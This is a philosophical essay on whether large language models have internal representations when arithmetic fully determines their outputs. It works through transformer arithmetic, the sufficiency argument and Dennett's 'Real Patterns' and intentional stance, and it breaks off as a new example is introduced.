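# Whether large language models have representations if mathematics fully specifies what they do

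## What a language model computes and what is meant by representation

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and running the model again. The model contains billions of *weights*, numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. To process a text, the model combines these weights with numbers derived from the text, using multiplication, addition and a few other simple functions. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*.

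Researchers also say that a model trained on the moves of a board game represents the board, or that a model completing a sentence represents the subject as plural. Some people object that talk of representation is unnecessary because the arithmetic already explains everything the model does (the sufficiency argument). Others reply, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns", that such talk captures organisation that the arithmetic does not make explicit. Both sides accept the arithmetic, so it is the place to start.

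### One forward pass

Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A single run of the model from text to probabilities is called a *forward pass*.

Before the pass begins, a separate routine cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers determined by the weights. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a Meta model small enough to run on a well-equipped home computer. Its list has 202,048 tokens, and each token's vector has 6,656 entries. The vectors then go through 52 layers in sequence, each consisting of an attention step and a small neural network.

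Attention moves information between positions in the text. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of weights, which yields three new vectors per position: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For position i the step is then

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, for every position j up to and including i

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

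where d is the number of entries in a query or key. The middle line is the *softmax* function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. (These attention "weights" change with every input, so they are activations in the sense used above.) The output is an average of the value vectors, tilted towards the positions whose keys best match the query.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". The query at "please" is (1, 0), and the three keys are (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0.2, 0), so the raw scores are 0.5, 1 and 0.2. After division by √2 and the softmax, "order" gets about 44 per cent of the weight, "refund" 31 and "please" 25. The vector at "please" now includes a contribution from all three tokens. A real layer does many such computations in parallel (32 in Muse Glimmer), adds the result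 to the vector already at that position, and rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range.

The second part of the layer treats each position separately. In the 2017 design it computes

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the vector at one position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of weights. ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. It looks trivial, but without it the two matrix multiplications would collapse into one and the network could compute nothing except weighted sums.

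Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, write out weights by hand for small jobs, and one of their layers takes just two numbers, x and y. The rows of W₁ are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), W₂ is (1, −1, 1), and b₁ and b₂ are zero. Multiplied out, the layer computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y − x)

If x is 3 and y is 5, the three terms are 3, 0 and 2, so the output is 5. If x is 5 and y is 3, the terms are 5, 0 and 0, so the output is again 5. The first two terms always add up to x, and the third adds y − x if y is larger and 0 otherwise. The layer therefore outputs the larger of its two inputs. None of its nine weights is labelled "larger", but anyone can prove from them that this is what the layer computes.

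After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix to get a score for every token on the list. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the last vector is (1.0, 0.5) and there are four candidate tokens, each standing for something a customer-service program might do next. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. A decoding routine then either takes the most probable token or draws one using a pseudo-random number.

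Many current models no longer use ReLU. The pseudocode for GPT-2 in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. GELU(3) is 2.996 and GELU(−1) is −0.159, where ReLU would give 3 and 0, and GELU bends smoothly near zero where ReLU has a sharp corner. Muse Glimmer uses SwiGLU, which passes one set of weighted sums through a similar curve and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by another set. The choice of function affects what a layer of a given size can compute. Yang and colleagues show that GELU layers can approximate the product of two activations, which requires a function with some curvature. The choice doesn't affect the dispute, because GELU and SwiGLU are formulas just as ReLU is, and one can still ask whether any of their outputs stands for something.

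### What "fully specified" covers

The *low-level account* of a model is the full description of it as arithmetic on its weights and activations. It consists of a short algorithm and a long list of weights. Phuong and Hutter fit the algorithm for a whole GPT-style model, including the procedures for training it and generating text, into fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. Muse Glimmer has around 30 billion weights. Nearly everything that makes a trained model different from a useless one is in the weights, since the same algorithm with random weights would produce gibberish.

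Hydari and Iqbal list what must be held constant to fix the output exactly: the weights, the text the model receives (including hidden instructions and earlier conversation), the decoding procedure, the state of the pseudo-random number generator, and the numerical environment. Given all of these, the output is a deterministic function of the input. Language models are random only in the drawing step, and fixing the generator's seed removes that randomness.

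The numerical environment can visibly change a model's output. Computers round, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and chips that split the work differently add in different orders. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always taking the most probable token to rule out randomness from sampling. Two of the runs diverged at a single word, where one gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91, while the other gave "have" 46.65 and "know" 46.64. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the twelve set-ups of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. A strict specification therefore has to include the number format and the order of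 operations, but these only add more arithmetic and don't support either side of the dispute.

Even the strictest specification doesn't state which algorithm the trained weights carry out. The 50 lines of pseudocode are also an algorithm, but every model of that design shares them. The two-number layer's algorithm is "Start from x and add any excess of y", which a reader can work out by studying the nine weights. For models with billions of weights, researchers have so far worked out only pieces. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) notes that researchers have perfect access to a model at the low level, down to changing any single number, while its high-level algorithms remain opaque.

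The finished list also leaves out why training produced these weights and no others. That depends on the training text, the quantity that training minimised, and a long series of small adjustments, none of which are in the list.

The remarks "it's only matrix multiplication" and "it only predicts the next token" are often made together, but they describe different things. The first describes the mechanism and is correct apart from the "only". The second describes what the first stage of training rewarded. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for drawing a conclusion about everything the trained system can do from that training goal. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point by analogy with evolution, which selects for reproductive success but has produced animals that track the truth about some things. The sufficiency argument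 does not need this fallacy, since its strong form rests on the mechanism alone.

### Three uses of "representation"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "representation", which people in machine learning use for more or less any activation. Phuong and Hutter call a token's vector its "vector representation", and Hydari and Iqbal call the last layer's activations "hidden representations". Every network has activations, so language models uncontroversially have representations in this loose sense.

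Cognitive scientists use "representation" in a stronger sense, to mean an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, illustrates the need for this sense with an invented exchange. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, receives "The doctor told the patient she was unwell. Who was unwell?" and answers "the patient". When "he" replaces "she", it answers "the doctor". A natural hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. In the machine-learning sense, this would be trivial, because the model has activations whatever it answers. In the stronger sense, it means that a particular state stands for the doctor's sex and affects the answer, which would have been different without that state. Harding argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis without an account of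 what representing is, but does not claim that the hypothesis is true. Philosophers disagree about the details, but most require at least that the state carry information and that the system use that information.

Representations of this kind are *subpersonal*, meaning that they belong to a part of the system, whereas beliefs belong to the whole system. It would be odd to say that a patch of someone's cortex, rather than the person, believes it is raining. Millière and Buckner accordingly treat beliefs and desires as a further question, to take up after the question about internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Their approach blurs the boundary somewhat, because they look for beliefs in an internal state that marks sentences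 as true or false. But they also point out that many accounts of belief require no such state and instead attribute beliefs on the basis of choices and behaviour. One can therefore consistently hold that a model has subpersonal representations but no beliefs or, on some theories, that it has beliefs but no such representations.

The dispute about the arithmetic is mainly about the cognitive-science sense. From here on "representation" has that sense unless marked otherwise.

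Any representation in this sense has a *vehicle*, the internal state that represents, and a *content*, what that state represents. On a paper map, a wavy line of blue ink is a vehicle and the course of a river is its content. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" and not "is". If the model represents whether the subject is singular or plural, the vehicle is some set of activations in a middle layer, and the content is that the subject is plural. Harding takes the vehicle to be a pattern of activations over many inputs, because one can find a regular link between activations and plural subjects only by comparing inputs.

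The dispute is about contents, because the low-level account includes every possible vehicle and its exact value but no contents.

### Probes, interventions and levels of description

Researchers who look for representations inside a model rely on two techniques. The first is a *probe*, a small separate classifier that they train to predict a property from the model's activations. For example, they run the model on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activations at one layer, and train the classifier to predict "singular" or "plural" from those numbers alone. Then they test it on new sentences. If it does well, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

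In an *intervention*, researchers change an activation while the model runs and observe how the output changes. Hydari and Iqbal's four-token example is small enough to work through one by hand. Overwriting the first entry of the last vector, (1.0, 0.5), with −1.0 changes the four scores to −1.5, −0.65, 0 and 1.0, and raises the probability of denying the request from 2 per cent to 61 per cent. This shows that the first entry affects the output, but not that it stands for anything, such as how suspicious the request is. Everything in the example still follows from the multiplication. The two sides disagree about what else one would need to find before saying that the entry has content, and about whether that content could ever amount to more than the multiplication.

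Both sides often state their positions using a scheme that the vision neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* applies it to language models. Marr held that an information-processing system must be described at three levels. The *computational* level covers what problem the system solves and why. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations it uses to solve the problem and the procedures that operate on them. The *implementational* level covers how physical material carries out those procedures.

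The two-number layer shows why the levels can come apart. At the computational level, it returns the larger of two numbers. At the algorithmic level, it starts from x and adds any excess of y. A different layer could take the average of the two numbers and add half the gap between them:

½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)]

For 3 and 5 this gives ½ (8 − 0 + 0 + 2), which is 5 again. The two layers give the same output for every input, so they solve the same problem, but they do it using different steps. A person who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which layer was running.

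Kelly considers the computational level of language models clear (predicting the next token) and the implementational level well understood (matrix multiplications on parallel hardware), but the algorithmic level poorly characterised. Harding likewise treats a model's manipulation of points in a high-dimensional space as implementation. Strictly speaking, this stretches Marr's scheme, because a matrix multiplication is an abstract operation that different chips carry out in different ways. But the convention is useful because it puts the low-level account and representation on different levels. A sceptic can then hold, as Harding notes, that explanations of these models exist only at the computational and implementational levels.

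Everyone in the dispute can accept that arithmetic determines all of a language model's outputs. The question is whether some of the model's activations also stand for game boards, cities or grammatical subjects, and whether saying so explains anything that the arithmetic does not.

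## The case that the mathematics already explains everything

The sufficiency argument, by which representations add nothing to the arithmetic, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Completeness: the weights, the input and the arithmetic that combines them determine every activation and every output of a language model.
2. Parsimony: an explanation should posit no more than it needs to account for what happens.
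3. So representations are idle. The low-level account already covers everything the model does, and nobody needs to posit anything further.

Completeness is hard to dispute. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Anyone with the file of weights can trace that word back through the layers to the tokens. Nowhere along the way does a multiplication take "the subject is plural" as an input. It takes numbers like 0.83. If the same numbers had turned up in a program that forecasts rain, the same multiplications would have given the same results, whatever the numbers stood for there. So even if some activations do have a content, the content seems to make no difference to what comes out. (The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a similar worry about whether mental states can cause anything if physical states already do.)

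Comparing language models with brains seems to help the sceptic. Neuroscientists have no complete account of what any human brain is doing, so when they say that a group of cells represents a location, they may be naming a mechanism that they can't yet describe. A language model has no such gap. Engineers wrote every operation in it, and Trott, in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, points out that they also know its weights exactly, which nobody can say of a brain. *Hostages* (2026) traces the operations to university calculus, linear algebra and probability.

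However, engineers did not choose the weights, and a model's particular algorithm depends on them, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) notes. People can therefore inspect the weights, but most of the algorithm remains hidden. This doesn't affect the completeness of the mathematics, since the weights determine the output whether or not anyone understands them. It matters more for parsimony, because what an explanation needs depends on what people want from it.

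### Who defends it

Hardly anyone seems to defend the argument in print. Critics tend to point to two works, and both rest on other grounds.

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London wrote in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare model doesn't really know anything "because all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". This resembles the sufficiency argument, with prediction in place of arithmetic, only when read out of context. The paper withholds the word "belief" mainly because a bare model has no access to an external reality against which to check its words, and it allows that systems built on language models could in principle warrant description in terms of beliefs. It comes closest to the sufficiency argument when it says that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what the model predicts.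 In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan wrote of reductionist readings, "I do not endorse such positions", and regretted not having worded the earlier paper more carefully.

The other, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", "without any reference to meaning". Levinstein and Herrmann quote it at length in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Its reason is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". This is a claim about the data, and it would be just as strong if nobody knew how the model worked.

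More recent sceptics also argue from intention and ambiguity rather than from the arithmetic. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that the outputs could have literal meaning only if they were produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) offers a semi-formal proof based on ambiguity. Roughly, two speakers could have different concepts and still use words in the same statistical patterns, so a model that learns only the patterns can't determine which concepts the words express.

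The claim about arithmetic appears mainly in the writings of people who reject it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls the inference from "it's only linear algebra" a "redescription fallacy", but names nobody who makes it. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) calls the habit of starting from low-level computational details the "Just an X" fallacy. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) raises the view that models are just number crunchers, then sets out to explain "why no one is tempted to say this". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest reconstruction, discussing a family of arguments that some other explanation makes mental states superfluous. It puts "it's just doing matrix multiplication" in quotation marks but gives no source.

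So not all sceptics make the sufficiency argument. It is still worth answering, because it is the only one of these arguments on which the completeness of the mathematics would settle whether language models have representations.

### Two neighbouring arguments

People often confuse the argument that the mathematics already explains everything with the argument that a model can't represent anything because engineers only trained it to predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply to the second argument that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. An investor may care only about returns and still have beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Keeping track of what is true might likewise help a model predict text. They don't claim that models do this. Accurate beliefs don't help in every environment, so they regard the question as largely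 empirical.

*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) illustrates how much a prediction can require. In one example, the reader has to continue a text about a monkey called Genius and can only guess. In another, the missing token follows a page of geometry, and a reader who knows some geometry and has read the page can be almost certain of it. The essay concludes that any very good predictor must have some sort of understanding. The geometry example doesn't support a conclusion that strong, since a model could also predict the token because the same page was in its training data. But it does show that "it can't be keeping track of anything" doesn't follow from "it only predicts".

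Another argument concerns contact with the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from the fact that many models have only text as input, output and training data, which makes it unclear whether they can represent anything and, if so, what. Goldstein and Levinstein treat this problem, known as symbol grounding, as a separate challenge. Shanahan gives the example that a person can find out whether a pot is full of water by walking over and looking, but a simple chatbot can't.

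Shanahan's way of closing this gap would not persuade someone who accepts the sufficiency argument. Shanahan describes a series of systems that runs from a bare model and a chatbot, through systems that take in images, fetch web pages or run code, to one that controls a robot. The word "belief" needs fewer caveats with each addition. But the model in each system still runs on arithmetic, and a camera image reaches it as numbers. If the low-level account makes representations unnecessary for explaining the chatbot, it also makes them unnecessary for explaining the robot, or a network trained to steer a robot and never to predict text.

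### Whether the two explanations compete

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that an argument of this kind works only if two conditions hold. The explanation that leaves out mental states must compete with the one that includes them, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second. The first must also be the better explanation. Their paper is about mental states in general, but both conditions also apply to representations.

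The mathematical and representational descriptions may not compete. Someone who says that certain activations represent a plural subject is claiming that some of the model's numbers stand for something. This adds no new numbers to the model, and if the representation affects the output, it does so through the multiplications. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for both descriptions by treating a model as a hierarchy of mechanisms. Some are as simple as reproducing a memorised fragment and others are more sophisticated, so a plain description of the simple ones can be correct without covering everything the model does.

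Two explanations can compete by giving different causes for the same behavior. Suppose a chatbot says that it is in pain. One explanation is that the model is conscious. Another is that its training text contains many human reports of pain, so it could be expected to produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that the second explanation is a plausible rival to the first. The arithmetic and the plural-subject representation do not compete in this way, because they are not different causes of the model's output.

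A sceptic can answer that parsimony applies to claims as well as to things, so any extra claim needs to be justified. That seems fair, but it changes the question from whether the low-level account leaves out any causes to whether it leaves anything unexplained.

### The same argument about brains

One way to test the argument is to apply it to a human brain, where most people would reject its conclusion. Suppose a person continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The state of her brain, the sounds that reach her ears and the laws of physics presumably determine every nerve impulse and every movement of her tongue. No step in that chain takes "the subject is plural" as an input either, because nerve cells respond to chemicals and voltages. If parsimony rules out representations in the model, it also rules out saying that her brain represents the subject as plural, or represents anything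 else. This holds even though nobody has written out the complete physical account, because the completeness premise concerns what determines the outcome, not what anyone knows.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that the sceptic must either accept that the reasoning also debunks human mental states or explain why the two kinds of explanation compete in a language model but not in a person. Millière and Buckner make the point with a piano, which is a collection of hammers striking strings and can still produce harmony. The example shows that the inference is invalid as it stands, but it doesn't show that language models represent anything, and Millière and Buckner don't use it to argue that they do.

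Some sceptics will accept the result for humans, and they have precedent in Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich, who both argued in the early 1980s that science might do away with beliefs and desires. But giving up representations is a bigger step, because someone who drops beliefs, which belong to whole people, can still say that cells in the visual cortex represent edges. The sufficiency argument removes both beliefs and representations in cells. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues quote, thought that if wanting something didn't literally cause people to reach for it, "it's the end of the world". His remark shows how much these sceptics would be giving up, but it doesn't refute their argument.

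The more serious problem for a consistent sceptic is where to stop, because there is a level of description below the mathematics. A chip multiplies by switching transistors, and the voltages in those transistors determine the output as completely as the weights do. If a complete account at one level meant that higher-level accounts explained nothing, then matrix multiplication would explain nothing either. As Grzankowski, Downes and Forber put it, a reductionist always has to say when the reduction has gone far enough.

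On one view, a system has only the functions that engineers have shaped it to perform. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer started adapting it for play. WD-40 was designed to displace water and is still only a water displacer on this view, however many people use it as a lubricant, because the company hasn't reformulated it for that. Engineers adjust a model's weights to make it better at predicting text and later at answering questions, so it predicts text and answers questions as well as crunching numbers. This is a reason to describe the whole model by its function, but not yet a reason to say that states inside it stand for things.

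The sceptic can give a good reason for stopping at the arithmetic instead of going down to voltages. The same multiplication can run on many different chips, and a list of voltages would miss what those runs have in common. But defenders of representations reason in the same way when they say that different activations, perhaps in different models, can have the same content. The sceptic can reply that chip designers guarantee the arithmetic, apart from rounding, while nobody guarantees that a researcher has found a content. But then the disagreement is about how good the evidence for representations is, and parsimony no longer decides it.

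The alternative is to accept that humans have representations and say what sets brains apart. One candidate is evolution, which preserved certain neural states because they helped animals find food or avoid predators. Some philosophers hold that this history gives the states a function and, with it, content. But training also involves selection. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out that in a simple model of reinforcement learning, a successful response gains weight much as a successful type of organism makes up a growing share of a population. A sceptic could reply that predicting text is the wrong kind of success to give a state content about, say, cities. That may be right, but it needs an argument about how content arises, which the list of weights doesn't provide.

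Others will point out that organisms, unlike language models, have bodies and needs, and can die from a mistake. Cognitive scientists still dispute whether the relevant mental phenomena require a body, as Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues note. Representation doesn't seem to require consciousness, although people are aware of some of their own thoughts. Whatever in a speaker's brain keeps track of singular and plural subjects mostly works without the speaker noticing, and cognitive scientists still say it involves representations.

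Even if one of these differences turns out to be decisive, it wouldn't support the sufficiency argument, because it would rule out representations on its own. If language models lack representations because they didn't evolve, for example, they would lack them even if we understood only half of how they work.

### Unlimited access to a brain

One proposed difference between brains and language models depends on the mathematics. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models* that people attribute mental states to each other because doing so lets them abstract from complicated mechanics and predict behaviour effectively. A sceptic can similarly argue that representations in the brain are a stopgap, useful until neuroscience is complete, whereas the mathematics already gives a complete account of language models.

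A thought experiment in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) tests this idea. In it, scientists have "free, unconstrained observational and experimental access to brains". They can record neural activity in any detail while an animal performs a task, and alter it as precisely as they like. Many writers on the mind, from Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor in the 1970s onwards, have answered that these scientists would still have a great deal of work to do before they could explain thought and behaviour.

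Researchers are already in roughly this position with language models, where only computing power limits what they can record and change, yet they still have a lot to find out. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) observes that there is no systematic theory of how large networks form internal concepts or of which forms of reasoning will appear at a given size. People can inspect parts of a network without knowing what sort of mathematical object the whole is. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that understanding a language model also requires studying its behavior, just as understanding a brain in neuroscience requires studying what the animal does.

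How much this weakens the sceptic's case depends on what counts as an explanation. Geiger and colleagues adopt a common standard, on which explaining an outcome means identifying what made the difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened otherwise, and making some control over it possible. The low-level account works rather well for answering what-if questions. We can find out exactly what the model would have written after "The key to the cabinet" by changing the input and running the arithmetic again.

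A full low-level account of a model, with every weight filled in, predicts the result of each test, provided that someone does the calculation. A common objection to the sceptic, made by Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, is that "it's matrix multiplication" fits every possible output and so predicts none. This is a good objection to the slogan, but it doesn't apply to the full account. Their example is the Sally-Anne task, a psychological test in which Sally leaves an object in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the person being tested has to say where Sally will look. A model that passes because it has a general ability to work out what other people believe should pass other tests of that ability too, whereas one that passes by superficial pattern matching should start to fail when the details change. The remark about matrices is compatible with both results.

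The mathematics doesn't supply a way to get from one result to the next. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice, and ask why the first is good on the pitchers of the 1970s and poor on how to whisk an egg. They argue that "next-token prediction" can't explain the difference because it describes both models. The two models have different weights, and the answer must be somewhere in those weights. But a person who reads the weights, or runs the models on one question after another, ends up with something like a look-up table and still doesn't know why the first model is good on one subject and poor on the other.

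Specifying a computation differs from explaining it, even for a nine-weight layer that outputs the larger of two numbers. Running the layer's arithmetic gives the answer for one pair at a time, and no one could check every pair. The description "it outputs the larger number" covers all pairs, and it is equally true of another layer that gets the same results with different weights. Parsimony can't rule out this description, because the list of weights alone doesn't provide the same generality.

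The sceptic can reasonably reply that "it outputs the larger number" is itself mathematics. Anyone can prove it from the weights, and it doesn't require any state of the layer to stand for anything. Kelly compares describing a language model by its training objective to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why rivers form the drainage systems they do. The comparison also applies to describing a model by its arithmetic. But drainage systems represent nothing, and geographers can describe their branches without assigning them meaning. Perhaps language models also need only better mathematics. Instead of saying that some activations represent a plural subject, a researcher could say that a certain pattern in a middle layer raises the score of "are" and lowers the score of "is".

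This reply concedes that the list of operations leaves something out, so it gives up the sufficiency argument in its original form. It also makes the defender's task harder, because finding organisation above the level of individual multiplications is no longer enough. The defender also has to show that a description of that organisation leaves something out if it never mentions what the states stand for. Such a description might not account for mistakes. If a model writes "The keys to the cabinet is", we can describe mathematically how the pattern was weak and "is" scored higher than "are". But to say that the model got the number of the subject wrong, we have to say what the pattern was supposed to track.

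## Dennett's reply that patterns above the mathematics are real

Daniel Dennett made the best-known argument that a complete low-level account can still leave something out, using people as his example. Physics presumably determines everything a person does, yet we predict each other from beliefs and desires and hardly ever from physics. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends a "mild realism" on which beliefs are more than a convenient fiction, because talk of beliefs picks out a pattern in what people do that is there even if nobody notices it. The argument requires only a system with a complete low-level account, so it also applies to language models.

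### Compressing a picture

The argument starts from six small pictures made of dots. A program prints each one as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white to make five black bars. It also changes some of the dots at random: 1 per cent in the cleanest picture, 10 per cent in another, 25 in two more, then 33 and finally 50. The bars are still discernible at 33 per cent, but the picture is indistinguishable from pure noise at 50.

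One way to send someone such a picture is to list whether each dot is black or white, which takes 900 bits, one per dot. This list, the *bit map*, works for any picture. If the picture has bars, a shorter message may do, such as "ten black, ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself.

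The saving depends on the noise. If each dot has a probability p of breaking the pattern, the best possible code for the exceptions needs on average

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

The message must also state the pattern itself. The table below assumes that this takes 100 bits, which is an arbitrary figure.

| Dots that break the pattern | Bits for the exceptions | Bits including the pattern | Saving on 900 bits |
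|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 173 | 727 |
| 10% | 422 | 522 | 378 |
| 25% | 730 | 830 | 70 |
| 33% | 823 | 923 | −23 |
| 50% | 900 | 1,000 | −100 |

These figures require a more efficient code than a plain list of exceptions. Giving the position of one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing the 90 exceptions at 10 per cent noise would already use up the 900 bits.

In the row for 33 per cent, people can see the bars, but describing them saves nothing for a single picture. The description can still be worth giving for many pictures, and Dennett treats each picture as a window on a much larger body of data. If a hundred pictures have the same bars and the same amount of noise, the sender states the pattern once and saves about 77 bits on every picture, or more than 7,500 in total.

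A sender also can't avoid long messages by giving each picture a short name. "Picture F" is short, but a code that could name every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

So far the receiver gets an exact copy, but often an approximate one is enough. Someone who says only "bars, with 25 per cent noise" leaves out the 730 bits of exceptions and will still be right about three dots in four. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both can get rich, and neither has to be wrong about the data. Engineers make Jones's choice whenever they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

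### A world with one law

In the dot pictures, noise prevents perfect prediction. A language model has no such noise once every detail of its computation is fixed, including the order of the additions. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, has no noise either. It is played on a grid of cells, each on or off, that all update together at each step. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on. Every other cell is off at the next step.

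For example, if the only cells on are three in a horizontal row, the middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The end cells have only one each, so they go off. The cells just above and below the middle have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

The rule is the entire physics of this world, so applying it predicts every later state without error. The completeness premise of the sufficiency argument is therefore true here by construction. Players still talk about *gliders*, groups of five cells that return to their original shape every four ticks, one cell further down and one further to the right. After 400 ticks, an undisturbed glider will be 100 cells down and 100 to the right. A program that updated every cell of a 200-by-200 grid would make 16 million updates to get the same answer.

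A glider is a pattern of cell states that travels, although no cell moves and the rule contains no reference to gliders. Predictions about it are conditional because stray cells in its path can destroy it. Players also have names for larger devices, such as the eater, which can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer from such parts. Dennett cites an estimate of about 10 trillion cells for a self-reproducing version, which would need a screen 3 kilometres across at a millimetre per cell.

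Suppose this computer plays chess against itself. One could predict its next move by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out White's best move. The second method is much quicker. It will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly, and it requires someone to have worked out which groups of cells stand for which moves.

A sceptic about representations can easily accept that gliders are real, because they don't represent anything. Gliders show that a description can be useful and objectively correct even in a world whose rule is already complete. The chess computer is a harder case for the sceptic, because the description that makes its moves easy to predict is about queens, threats and checkmate.

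### What the Martians miss

Predicting the chess computer's move by working out the best one is an example of the *intentional stance*. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares this stance with two other methods. From the physical stance, we predict a system from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

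For Dennett, a system is a believer in the full sense if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A lectern doesn't meet this condition, because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put, but we already knew that it would.

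The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who were good enough at physics could predict everything we do from the movements of particles, without needing to attribute beliefs or desires to us. It might then seem that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers too limited to do the physics.

Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how the broker's fingers will dial and the vocal cords will vibrate. But countless other finger movements and sounds, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. The same goes for someone who knows every detail of one spark plug but doesn't realise that a different device could go in the same socket.

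The Martians could reply that they can rerun their physics with any other movement and correctly predict that the order goes through. But physics alone doesn't identify which of the endless possible changes belong together. To group the runs correctly, the Martians would have to notice that somebody orders 500 shares in all of them, and they would then have the concept they had supposedly done without. Their physics left out no event or force, even when they missed this pattern, so it was complete in the same way as the low-level account of a language model.

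A prediction contest in the same essay shows how much less information and calculation a prediction needs when it uses the pattern. A human and a Martian watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. From these few sentences, the human predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same result by calculating many physical events, including how the car brakes at an intersection five miles away. Dennett notes that the Martian could also calculate what the human will predict, but would be baffled that anyone with so little information could get it right.

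### Two boxes and a wire

The stockbroker example shows why it matters to group cases correctly, but a sceptic might still find a way to describe the group without mentioning what anything means. Dennett's 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* has an example that addresses this objection.

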